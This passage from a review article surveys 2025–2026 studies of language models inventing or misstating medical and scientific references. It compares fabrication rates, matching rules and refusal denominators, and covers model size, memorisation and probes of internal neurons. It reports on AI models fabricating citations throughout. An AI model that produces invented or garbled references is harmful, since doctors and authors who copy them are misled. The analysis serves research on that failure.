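where *M* is the number of characters that match in sequence and *T* is the total number of characters in both titles. A score of 0.90 or more made the paper a candidate, so two titles of 100 characters each needed at least 90 in common. The researchers then reviewed every candidate by hand to exclude similar titles that belonged to different papers. They sorted the responses into four categories.

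| Category | Rule | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The title matches a real paper, and at least one identifier leads to it | 7,581 | 30.9% |
| Partial match | The title matches a real paper, but no identifier leads to it | 2,948 | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | The title matches nothing in the four indexes | 13,580 | 55.4% |
| Declined | The model refused to supply a reference | 409 | 1.7% |

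Partial matches are misdescribed references, and so are many of the verifiable ones, because those needed only the right title and one working identifier. The team therefore also compared the journal, year and authors with the paper's record. Authors' surnames and first initials had to match in order, although a model could shorten the list with "et al." Only 14.9% of all responses were correct in all these fields. Some of these references may still have contained errors, because the test did not cover volume or page numbers.

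Fabrication ranged from 10.2% of responses for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small Mistral model that gave no verifiable references. The five models first released in 2026 did better than the 26 models overall, with 35.3% of responses fabricated and 31.8% correct in every field. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of fully correct responses, 54.6%, and GPT-5.5 reached 48.1%. Eleven models were fully correct in fewer than 10% of responses.

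The gap between Claude Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval 41.8% to 66.9%) and GPT-5.5 (39.4% to 57.2%) could be due to chance. The intervals are wide despite the thousands of responses because there were only 69 passages, and a model's repeated answers about the same passage tend to succeed or fail together.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were not consistently better or worse than proprietary ones. The open-weight DeepSeek-R1 fabricated 33.6% of its responses, a lower rate than ten of the 15 proprietary models. OpenAI's two open-weight models fabricated 78.6% and 89.2% of theirs.

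#### Results by field

Among the verifiable references, 97.1% had the correct journal and 95.8% the correct year, but only 51.7% had the correct author list. A given author list appears in print far less often than a journal's name. Partial matches were less accurate on all three details, with the right journal in 67.7% and the right year in 65.0%.

Models that named real papers about equally often could differ widely in how well they named the authors.

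| Model | Verifiable references, as a share of all responses | Correct author lists, as a share of verifiable references |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4% | 21.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper almost as often as Claude Opus 4.6, but it made so many authorship errors that only 19.9% of its responses were correct in every field. These errors may not matter to a doctor who only wants to find the article, since the title and identifier are enough, but an author who copies the reference into a manuscript will copy the wrong names too.

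The study gives less information about PMIDs because a correct DOI was enough for a reference to count as verifiable. When the team accepted only PMIDs, the share of verifiable references fell from 30.9% to 18.0%. Some of that drop may come from wrong PMIDs and some from responses that gave only a DOI, which the prompt allowed.

#### Declining

Claude Opus 4.8 declined in 52.1% of its responses and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 14.9%, both giving a lack of reliable reference details as the reason. The other 24 models declined less than 3% of the time, and most never did. Among these 24, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate, 13.0%.

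#### Passages that had carried a fabrication in print

In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was a fabrication they had found earlier in a published paper. The other 19 had contained real references. The team tested whether the same text would lead a model to invent the same reference, and it hardly ever did. The titles that models gave for the 50 passages with fabricated references had an average similarity of 0.34 to the published fabrications, on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 0.1% of the identifiers overlapped.

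This choice of passages may have raised the overall fabrication rate. Those 50 passages already lacked a real paper at that point in the text, perhaps because few papers fit the statement. The main results pool both kinds of passage, so they do not show how the models would have done on ordinary text alone.

The study also has no count of unsupported citations, because the team did not judge whether the real papers supported the passages. A real work missing from all four indexes would have counted as fabricated. This was probably uncommon, since OpenAlex recovered 548 real works from outside the biomedical literature.

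### Orthopaedics, neurocritical care and ear, nose and throat medicine

Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, turned 70 recommendations from four American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons guidelines into questions. Five medical students each put all 70 to the paid version of ChatGPT-5 in February and March 2026, and compared its 2,736 references with PubMed. They classified 195 references (7.13%) as fabricated. Of all references, 37.28% had the wrong PMID, 30.70% the wrong title, 27.49% the wrong page numbers, 16.23% the wrong authors and 7.24% the wrong year. All seven fields checked were correct in 49.34% of the references.

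The 7.13% rate is hard to compare with other rates because studies classify wrong titles differently. Many of the wrong titles were cut short or combined the titles of similarly named studies. Topaz and colleagues would have counted a combined title as fabricated if it matched no real paper closely enough, so their rule might have given a much higher rate for the same references.

Of the 350 answers, 28 (8%) had no error in any reference, which is more than one would expect if errors were independent. A typical answer had eight references, and if each had an independent 49.34% chance of being correct, all eight would be correct in about 0.4% of answers (0.4934⁸ ≈ 0.0035). For an answer with six references, the figure would be 1.4%. Errors therefore seem to have clustered in some answers. Web search may be one reason, since ChatGPT could start a search automatically, but the students did not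 record when it did.

In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) tested GPT-5.3, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3 with search switched off. On 10 March 2026, they asked each model for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with conditions such as brain haemorrhage. The prompt told the models to rely on their training data, name papers from 2020 or later and avoid fabrication. Two specialists checked all 300 references without knowing which model had written them.

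GPT-5.3 fabricated 27% of its references, Grok-4 fabricated 50% and DeepSeek-V3 fabricated 8%. Including references with smaller errors raised the rates to 69%, 73% and 23%. Each model supplied only 100 references, and the difference between GPT-5.3's and Grok-4's fabrication rates was not statistically significant. GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 omitted the PMID and DOI from about 60% of their fabricated references, compared with 42% and 54% of all their references. A missing identifier was therefore only weak evidence of fabrication, and including one did not show that a reference was real.

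*Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots* (Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of ChatGPT and three of Gemini, all from 2024 and 2025, on references in ear, nose and throat medicine. The researchers chose 25 guideline topics, each based on a paper with at least 100 citations, and asked every chatbot for references on three consecutive days, collecting 1,947 in total. ChatGPT-4.1 with web search was the most accurate, at 51%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, at 41%. The four versions without search did worse. A reference with a wrong DOI counted as inaccurate, but a missing DOI did not disqualify it.

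Between 0% and 26% of the references in a chatbot's list were completely false, depending on the version and the day. Smaller errors were common too. Some wrong DOIs differed from the right one only in the last digit and so pointed to a different paper. Some of the wrong author names seemed to come from other works named on the same web page.

The answers also changed from day to day. Each chatbot included the original guideline paper on all three days for at most 20% of the topics. Researchers who ask each question only once, as Seifi and Seyfi did, may therefore get a noticeably different rate if they repeat the study the next day with the same model.

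### Why the rates differ

Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model, vary widely between studies. It was one of five tools that gave no hallucinated references in *Trust, truth and transparency*, a study of surgical information from nine AI tools. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, only 13.1% of its responses were verifiable. In *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 78.5% of its references as "complete misses".

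#### What counts as invented

Gao and colleagues gave five free chatbots the abstracts of 40 articles from *BMJ*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and asked for ten related references for each. A reference earned one point each for a correct DOI, a correct PMID and a correct Google Scholar link, and another if the original article had cited it. Of the 2,000 references, 47.8% earned no points and were classed as complete misses. These were not necessarily fabricated, because a real and relevant paper would also score zero if all three identifiers were wrong and the original article had not cited it. Only 372 references had a correct PMID and 624 a correct DOI, so the complete misses may well include many real papers.

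Two dermatology studies used other definitions of a hallucinated reference. In their *Comparative Evaluation* of three chatbots' answers about rosacea, Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) called a reference hallucinated only if they could find no corresponding publication. *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* also counted references to real papers if at least two of the title, first author and year were wrong.

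Suppose a model cites the January 2009 *BMJ* article on older adults readmitted to hospital with adverse drug reactions. It gives the exact title, but the authors are all invented, the year is wrong, and the PMID, DOI and Google Scholar link all lead to other papers. The studies would classify this reference as follows.

| Study | Category | Included in the study's rate of invented references or complete misses? |
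|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Partial match | No |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Real, with several wrong fields | No |
| Seifi and Seyfi | Major error | No |
| Uçar and colleagues | Inaccurate | No |
| *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?* | Hallucinated | Yes |
| Walters and Wilder | Fabricated | Yes |
| Gao and colleagues | Complete miss, if the original article did not cite the study | Yes |

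The word "hallucination" adds to the confusion because Seifi and Seyfi apply it to any inaccuracy in a reference, even a misspelt name. They report a hallucination rate of 69% for GPT-5.3, although the model fabricated only 27% of its references.

#### Topic and prompt

Fabrication rates also vary with the subject. In the neurocritical care study, the three models together fabricated 6.7% of their references on blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage, where several large trials exist. They fabricated 50% on multimodal monitoring, which combines several measurements of the injured brain and lacks large randomised trials. Grok-4 alone ranged from 0% on raised pressure in the skull to 90% on multimodal monitoring, though each of its figures is based on only ten references. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had found a similar spread with GPT-3.5, from 10% in immunology to 75% in lung medicine, also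 with small numbers.

A request for any ten papers on a broad subject lets the model name the ones it has learned best. Topaz and colleagues asked for one reference to fit a particular statement, which left the model less choice. This may help explain why DeepSeek-V3 fabricated 8% of its references in neurocritical care, while the later DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a verifiable reference in fewer than half of its responses to Topaz's passages. However, the neurocritical care prompt excluded papers from before 2020, which made it harder in another way.

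Some prompts assume that the model has a source. Uçar and colleagues asked a question about rosacea, then requested full citations for "the specific external references used". They had not enabled web search, so the models had used no external references, and an honest reply would have had to say so. Gao and colleagues added a second prompt asking the chatbots to confirm the DOI, PMID and link of each reference. They concluded that this did not seem to help, but they did it for every list, so they had nothing to compare the results with.

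#### Search

Grok 4 gave no hallucinated references in the surgical study, but it fabricated half of its references in the neurocritical care study, where Seifi and Seyfi had disabled search. The studies differed in other ways, so search may not explain the whole gap. Pastucha and colleagues compared search more directly by testing the same models with and without it, and both models did better with it. Search does not always prevent invention. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every chat tool except OpenEvidence, a service built for clinicians, returned some hallucinated references.

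### Refusals and the denominator

A fabrication rate is a fraction, and studies differ in what they put in the denominator. If *F* is the share of all responses that are fabricated and *D* is the share in which the model declines, the fabrication rate among the responses that contain a reference is

*F* / (1 − *D*)

For Claude Opus 4.8, *F* is 10.2% and *D* is 52.1%, so 10.2 / 47.9, or 21.3%, of the references it supplies are fabricated. Out of 1,000 requests, the model would decline 521 and supply 479 references, 102 of them fabricated.

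Both percentages are correct, but they have different uses. A hospital can use the 10.2% to estimate how many fabricated references its doctors will receive from 1,000 requests, while a doctor who already has a reference from the model can use the 21.3% to estimate the chance that the article doesn't exist.

The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated references in 13.0% of all responses, which is worse than Opus 4.8. But it declined in fewer than 3% of responses, so it fabricated at most 13.4% of the references it supplied, and by that measure it did better than Opus 4.8. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 is similarly uncertain. Its verifiable share was 77.6%, so it fabricated references in at most 22.4% of responses, and since it rarely declined, its rate was at least Sonnet 4.5's 13.0%. Opus 4.8's lower overall rate may therefore come entirely from declining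 more often, not from recalling papers better.

Counting refusals in the denominator also lowers a model's accuracy. Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time, so at most 47.9% of its responses could have been correct in every field. This puts it at a disadvantage in any ranking by fully correct responses, even though refusals don't mislead anyone.

Because refusals were rare, leaving out all 409 raises the fabrication rate for the 26 models combined only from 55.4% to 56.3%. The choice of denominator has a larger effect on the share correct in every field, which was 48.3% among verifiable references but only 14.9% among all responses.

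Rates per reference also don't show how many references a model supplies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 43 references in response to 20 questions about rosacea, while DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 103 and ChatGPT-5.2 gave 152 in response to the same questions. If their fabrication rates were equal, a ChatGPT user would have received about three and a half times as many fabricated references as a Claude user. Rates per answer can also differ from rates per reference. In the orthopaedic study, 49.34% of references were free of errors, but only 8% of answers were.

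### Models without a published count

The newest model Topaz and colleagues tested came out in May 2026, and the orthopaedic and neurocritical care teams had collected their answers by the end of March. Their figures therefore do not cover the strongest models on the market in December 2026 (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4), nor do they cover Claude Opus 5.5 or Mistral Large 4. The 26-model study included no models from Amazon or from the Chinese developer of Kimi.

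These newer models may well fabricate less, as the 2026 models in the study did relative to the whole set. Topaz and colleagues suggest that more recent training data may explain part of that improvement. But the whole set also included many small and old models, so the difference between 55.4% and 35.3% does not predict how much the next release will improve.

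## What a model remembers of a paper: frequency, model size and separate fields

A language model can reproduce a paper's details from memory if its training text repeated them often enough. How much repetition it needs depends on the model's size and on the detail, so a model may give a paper's title exactly but get the coauthors wrong.

### Repeated records and rare ones

Each time a reference appears in the training text, training slightly raises the probability the model gives to that exact sequence of tokens. The title and first author of a landmark trial appear in thousands of reference lists, and also in guidelines, lecture notes and news reports. After enough repetitions, the correct details are the most probable continuation at every step. A paper that appears only a few times changes the weights far less, so names and words from other papers on the subject often remain more probable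 than the correct ones.

Small differences in the probability of getting each detail right become large over a whole reference, because the probabilities multiply. Suppose a reference contains ten details that the model cannot infer from the others, such as coauthors' surnames and groups of digits. If the model has a 0.99 probability of getting each detail right, it gets all ten right about 90% of the time. At 0.9 the figure is about 35%, and at 0.5 it is about 0.1%.

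Models often fill in the missing details with pieces of real papers. In one example from Niimi's *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), GPT-4.1 answered a request for papers on a customer analysis method with "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". No such paper exists. Its first two listed authors have the surnames, but not the initials, of two researchers who wrote a real marketing paper together. The words "RFM and CLV: Using" open the title of a different paper by three other people. The journal is real, but the rest of the title and the page numbers are invented.

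Other titles are wrong but close enough for a reader to identify the paper. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared six models that supplied citations for the same 63,944 passages. The study searched a database for the titles, then examined 100 unmatched ones from each of two models. Of GPT-5.1's 100, 51 were misworded titles of real works, 28 were fabricated, and 21 were exact matches that the search had missed. Of the 100 from the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, 24 were misworded, 73 were fabricated, and 3 were missed matches.

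The search had failed to match 29.5% of GPT-5.1's references and 60.5% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's, so the models invented about 8% and 44% of all their references, respectively. These are rough estimates, because 100 titles is a small sample and another language model sorted them. But they show that a study with a strict rule for matching titles may count many real papers as fabricated when a model gets their titles partly wrong.

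### Model size and the amount of literature

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured how recall depends on model size and on how much people have written about a topic. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and evaluated the 8,913 they received. The topics, four of which concerned health, ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex index, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32.

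A program called SourceVerify compared each reference's title, authors, year, journal and identifier with online records. A matching field earned points, a contradicted field lost the same number, and a missing field did not count. The team multiplied the result by a score for relevance to the topic to get a figure they call quality, which runs from 0 to 1. A relevant reference with the right title, journal and year but the wrong authors and identifier would score only 0.10.

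Matthew Smith, the first author, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it, so the other four authors checked the program against human judgements. Its results matched 94.4% of 301 ratings, and it never classed an invented reference as real. All 17 mismatches were real papers that it had failed to confirm, so the scores may slightly understate what the models recalled.

The team fitted a formula to the results of 16 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families:

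quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

- *P* is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model. The fitted constants match the reported scores only if *P* is in billions.
- *S* is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex. It stands in for the amount of training text on the topic, which outsiders cannot inspect.
- α, here 1.48, sets how strongly model size affects quality.
- β, here 0.46, sets how strongly the amount of literature affects quality.
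- γ, here −5.19, is a constant that sets the overall level.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). It turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, along an S-shaped curve.

Because of the logarithms, each tenfold increase in *P* or *S* adds a fixed amount inside the brackets. Straight lines fitted to the data give a rough estimate of the effect on quality itself. Ten times the parameters adds about 0.22, the slope within the Llama family, and ten times the literature adds about 0.08. A thousandfold difference in literature is three tenfold steps, or 3 × 0.08 = 0.24, so having a thousandth of the papers on a topic lowers quality about as much as using a model a tenth of the size.

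The next table shows the values that the full formula predicts for the four health topics at three model sizes within the range the team tested.

| Topic | Works in OpenAlex | 4 billion parameters | 40 billion | 400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 8,504,910 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Infectious disease | 469,401 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Malaria prevention | 13,463 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Insecticide-treated bed nets for malaria | 1,331 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

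A 400-billion-parameter model asked about bed nets should do slightly worse than a 40-billion-parameter model asked about health in general. Some steps in the table are larger than 0.22 because the S-shaped curve is steeper in the middle than a straight line through all the data.

Individual models can differ greatly from these predictions. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality, with 42 percentage points from model size and 18 from the topic. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in training. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, for example, have the same number of parameters but scored 0.32 and 0.05. Still, quality tended to rise with the amount of literature on a topic in 37 of the 38 models.

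#### Small and large models

The smallest models recalled hardly any papers and filled in a template instead. SourceVerify could verify 22 of the 215 references that Llama 3.2 1B gave. Eight of the model's nine political science references were to Robert Dahl's 1971 book *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

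Larger models recalled more papers, including less-cited ones. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B named had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Smith and colleagues expected this, because a paper with few citations probably appears less often in training text.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had the highest overall score, 0.85. It scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on a rare topic, preventing school dropout in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the school dropout topic, while the rounded constants above give about 33 trillion. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the largest model in the fit, which had 405 billion parameters. For a medical question with only a few dozen relevant papers, using a larger model is therefore impractical,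 and searching a database makes more sense.

In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, the smallest model from every developer with models of several sizes also had the lowest rate of verifiable references. The rate was 2.2% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 36.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. Both models use 17 billion parameters for each token, but Scout has 109 billion in total and Maverick has 400 billion. In Smith and colleagues' test, Scout scored 0.21 and Maverick 0.61. These gaps fit Smith and colleagues' finding that total size predicts recall even in models that use only part of their weights at a time. Neither study can rule out that other differences in how Meta trained the two models contributed to the gaps.

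### Signal and interference

Smith and colleagues explain the formula with an idea from research on the internal workings of neural networks. A model represents each fact as a direction in a space with many dimensions. It has more facts to represent than dimensions, so the directions overlap, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. If vᵢ is the direction for fact *i*, retrieving that fact gives

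rᵢ = ⟨vᵢ, vᵢ⟩ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩

The angle brackets denote the overlap between two directions, or how closely they align. The first term is the signal from the fact itself, and the second is the total interference from all the other facts. In a space of *N* dimensions, the typical overlap between two random directions is about 1/√*N*, which is 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions and 0.001 for a million.

On this account, a model recalls a fact when the signal is stronger than the interference. Repetition in training strengthens the signal, and more parameters weaken the interference by providing more dimensions. If a model has seen a paper's second author only a few times, the signal for the correct name is weak, and interference from the overlapping traces of other authors can be stronger.

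The team makes three assumptions to get from this picture to the formula. The strength of the signal is a power of the number of repetitions, the number of usable dimensions is a power of *P*, and the number of repetitions of any one fact is a power of *S*. The ratio of signal to interference is then a power of *P* multiplied by a power of *S*. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum like the one in the formula.

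The team chose the logistic function σ to keep quality between 0 and 1, and describes this choice as "motivated by but not derived from the superposition account". The experiment shows only the combined effect of the three assumptions, so it cannot confirm any of them separately.

The same data would fit a simpler explanation, which is that a topic with millions of works has more famous papers, and a model that may list any ten can list those. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers only the papers a model recalls best, not the topic as a whole. To show that repetition improves recall, researchers would have to train models on text in which they control how often each fact appears.

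### How many citations a paper needs

A paper's own citation count measures repetition more closely than the amount of literature on its topic does. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) had GPT-4.1 list five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, without a search, and checked the 100 references in Google Scholar. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched real papers but had at least one error, and 17 matched no known paper.

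For 81 references to real papers, Niimi used a program to measure how similar the generated text was to the true record, with 1 meaning identical. Similarity rose by about 0.20 for every tenfold increase in citations. Niimi then fitted an S-shaped curve and identified two thresholds:

- **About 90 citations**: the midpoint of the fitted curve, where Niimi believes the model begins to shift from composing references to recalling them.
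- **About 1,200 citations**: the point from which references tended to be nearly word-perfect. The exact figure, 1,248, is the citation count of the least-cited paper in that group.

Neither threshold is a safe cut-off. The similarity measure gave a high score, 0.80, to a reference with false coauthors, journal and page numbers. The model also made errors in references to papers with 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. These citation counts date from October 2025, but GPT-4.1's training data ends in June 2024, so the papers had fewer citations when the model was trained.

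Both thresholds come from one model and one field, computer science. Smith and colleagues' results suggest that a larger model would need fewer repetitions. A medical paper might need more citations than a computer science paper to be repeated as often, because blogs and online discussions of AI research also repeat the titles of well-known computer science papers.

Lack of repetition does not explain the error in the reference to the paper with 19,612 citations. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in *Communications of the ACM* in 2020. GPT-4.1 gave the correct authors and journal for the second paper, but called it "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" and dated it 2023. It gave the volume as 66, which fits the false year; the 2020 volume was 63. Niimi counted this as a real paper with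 errors, but a study that checked references by title would have counted it as fabricated.

Niimi suggests that similar records interfere with one another, as similar patterns can merge in some models of associative memory, but presents this as an analogy rather than proof of the mechanism. Such mixing could easily happen in medicine, where many trials of the same drug have nearly the same title. In the test of ChatGPT-5 on orthopaedic guidelines, some references combined the titles of similarly named studies.

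### Which details a model recalls

Niimi also checked seven fields in each of the 68 partly wrong references. The model began to get titles and first authors right at relatively low citation counts. Coauthors and journals were almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable even for highly cited papers. According to Niimi, this is because people often mention a paper's title and first author in ordinary text, whereas the other details rarely appear outside reference lists.

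Chen and colleagues compared fields on a much larger scale, collecting 108,000 references on 50 computer science topics from nine open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. They looked up each reference in OpenAlex and had GPT-5.4-mini search the web to settle unclear cases. Two experts checked a sample of 200 verdicts and agreed with 93% of them.

Every model was least accurate on authors. When the prompt asked for 15 references, no model gave the correct authors for more than 13.3% of them, and the share of completely correct references ranged from 0.4% to 8.0%. Changing the citation style, for example from APA to the Vancouver style common in medicine, made no significant difference.

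Asking for fewer references helped. One version of Qwen3 gave the correct title for 57.1% of references when asked for five and 32.5% when asked for 15. Across all the models, the first two references in a list were more accurate than the rest, probably because models tend to start with the papers they recall best.

In a study of mental health references, however, authors appear to be the field most often correct. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write six literature reviews and found 141 real papers among its references. The table compares their results with those for Qwen2.5-32B, the model with the most fully correct references in the computer science study.

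| Field | Correct in all references, Qwen2.5-32B, computer science | Correct in references to real papers, GPT-4o, mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 13.1% | 85.1% |
| Title | 40.2% | 84.4% |
| Year | 40.6% | 76.6% |
| Journal or conference | 38.6% | 84.8% |
| DOI | 53.5% | 62.2% |

The first column includes invented papers, which lowers every figure. The high figure for authors in the second column probably comes from how Linardon and colleagues defined a real paper. Like Walters and Wilder, they required both the title and the authors to match closely, which excluded references with a real title but invented authors. Topaz and colleagues matched biomedical papers by title and found that the author list was by far the weakest field they compared, so this result does not rest on computer science alone.

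Author lists are also hard to get right because they contain several separate facts. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each of six coauthors right, it will get the whole list right only about 53% of the time. The year is easier because it is a single fact with few plausible values.

#### The publication year

Results on how accurately models give the publication year seem to conflict. In Niimi's partly wrong references, the accuracy of the year was almost uncorrelated with the number of citations (*r* = 0.038). Niimi concluded that models rarely learn a particular paper's year and instead estimate when research on the topic was most active. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, however, 95.8% of the verifiable references had the correct year.

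The researchers differed mainly in which references they scored. Verifiable references had both a real title and a working identifier, so these were the papers the models recalled best. Among references with a real title but no working identifier, only 65.0% had the right year. Niimi scored only references with at least one error, which excluded the 15 where the model had recalled everything correctly, including the year.

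GPT-4.1 may also have taken the year from Niimi's prompt, in which Niimi asked for "recent" papers and included a sample record dated 2023. Niimi analyses four faulty references as typical errors, and all four are dated 2023, although the real papers appeared between 2020 and 2022. Under these conditions, a low correlation between citation count and the accuracy of the year does not show that a model cannot learn publication years.

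### Signals and neurons inside the model

Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect wrong fields from the numbers Qwen2.5-32B computes as it processes a reference. Each of the model's 64 layers produces a long list of these numbers for every token. The researchers measured success by the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen wrong field higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 0.5.

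Probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field they were trained for, but only between 0.46 and 0.59 on other fields, which is close to guessing. A probe that recognised false authors was therefore almost useless for recognising a false DOI. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in different fields separately. Part of the gap may reflect differences in the text, since names have little in common with strings of digits. When the team repeated the test on a Mistral model, probes transferred better between fields, so the separation is not equally strong in all models.

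The team then searched for neurons, the small computing units inside each layer, that were more active when a field was wrong. Out of about 1.77 million neurons, they selected between 30 and 224 for each field. To test whether these neurons cause errors, they switched them off or quadrupled their activity while the model wrote references. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

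| Field | Correct with no change | Its selected neurons off | Its selected neurons at four times normal | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Journal or conference | 41.2% | 35.1% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Switching off the selected neurons made titles and authors more accurate and hardly affected DOIs, but it made years and journals less accurate. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so a gain of six percentage points is about six references. Switching off the selected neurons gave better results than switching off random ones for four of the five fields, but this could be due to chance (*p* = 0.062). Neurons selected for one field could also affect another. Switching off the title neurons raised year accuracy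 to 54.5%, while switching off the year neurons lowered it.

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether it will hallucinate an answer to a short factual question. The same neurons predicted hallucinations in versions of the models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, which suggests that these neurons arise early in training.

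Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work on *H-Neurons* with two small Google models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. The selected neurons still detected hallucinations well on biomedical questions, scoring 0.97 for Gemma and 0.96 for MedGemma, where 0.5 would again be guessing. The test was easier than real use, because the team kept only questions that a model had answered correctly all ten times or never.

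The results did not support the claim that hallucination has a particular location in the model. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma, 19 behaved very much like neurons the method had not selected. Repeating the selection on resampled data produced sets that only partly overlapped. The selected neurons therefore seem to be arbitrary members of larger groups that carry the same information. Switching them off did not make the models more truthful. Gemma's accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, and MedGemma's on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%.

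Cavus and colleagues did not test references or the neurons that Chen and colleagues selected. Chen's team also used a more stable method, keeping only neurons that appeared in more than 60% of 20 repeated selections. Even so, there is much stronger evidence for using internal signals to warn that a detail may be wrong than for switching off neurons to correct it. Such a warning system needs access to the model's internal calculations, which the developers of commercial chatbots have but doctors do not.

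### Well-known and less-known topics in medicine

The citation thresholds and the experiments on neurons for separate fields come only from computer science references, but the effect of familiarity also appears in medicine. Linardon and colleagues chose three mental disorders that differ in how much the public and researchers know about them. In June 2025, they asked GPT-4o for a general review of each disorder and a specialised review of its digital treatments, such as online therapy.

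| Disorder | Familiarity | Fabricated references | Real references with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | High | 4 of 68 (6%) | 41 of 64 (64%) |
| Binge eating disorder | Moderate | 17 of 60 (28%) | 26 of 43 (60%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | Low | 14 of 48 (29%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |

The abstract gives the last figure as 20 of 34, or 59%, but the detailed results support 10 of 34. Fabrication was much less common for depression than for the other two disorders, which had almost the same rate. Errors in the details of real papers were especially common for body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or minor flaws in one's appearance. These errors are consistent with partial recall, in which the model retains enough to name the paper but not enough to complete the reference.

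Fabrication was more common with the narrower question for binge eating disorder (46% in the specialised review, 17% in the general one) but less common for body dysmorphic disorder (24% and 32%). Linardon and colleagues used only one answer to each prompt, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Seifi and Seyfi also found large differences between topics in neurocritical care, but from even fewer references per topic.

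Familiarity may also depend on where the research took place. *Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication* (2025) tested four models, now outdated, on research about how people in ten countries seek and use information. More than 80% of the DOIs they gave for India and Bangladesh were invalid, compared with about 48% for the United Kingdom and 50% for South Korea. The topic is library science, so the result is only indirect evidence about medicine. A doctor looking for studies from Bangladesh might face the same problem, because the models' training data probably includes less text about research from there.

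That study checked only whether each DOI existed in Crossref, not whether the paper was real or the DOI belonged to it. It therefore counted a real paper as a failure if its DOI was missing from Crossref, and an invented paper as a success if it carried another paper's DOI. Rates of invented papers and false DOIs can vary independently. Mugaanyi et al. (2024) compared GPT-3.5's references in the natural sciences and the humanities. According to Linardon and colleagues, the fabrication rates were similar, at 27.3% and 23.4%, but false DOIs were far more common in the humanities, at 89.4% against 61.8%.

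Some real papers have no DOI. *Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication* cites a finding that 45% of the references in a Kenyan eye health journal lacked one. The prompt in the ten-country study asked for 20 real citations with valid DOIs, so a model that correctly recalled a Kenyan paper without a DOI could meet the request only by inventing one.

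## Missing, recent and paywalled sources

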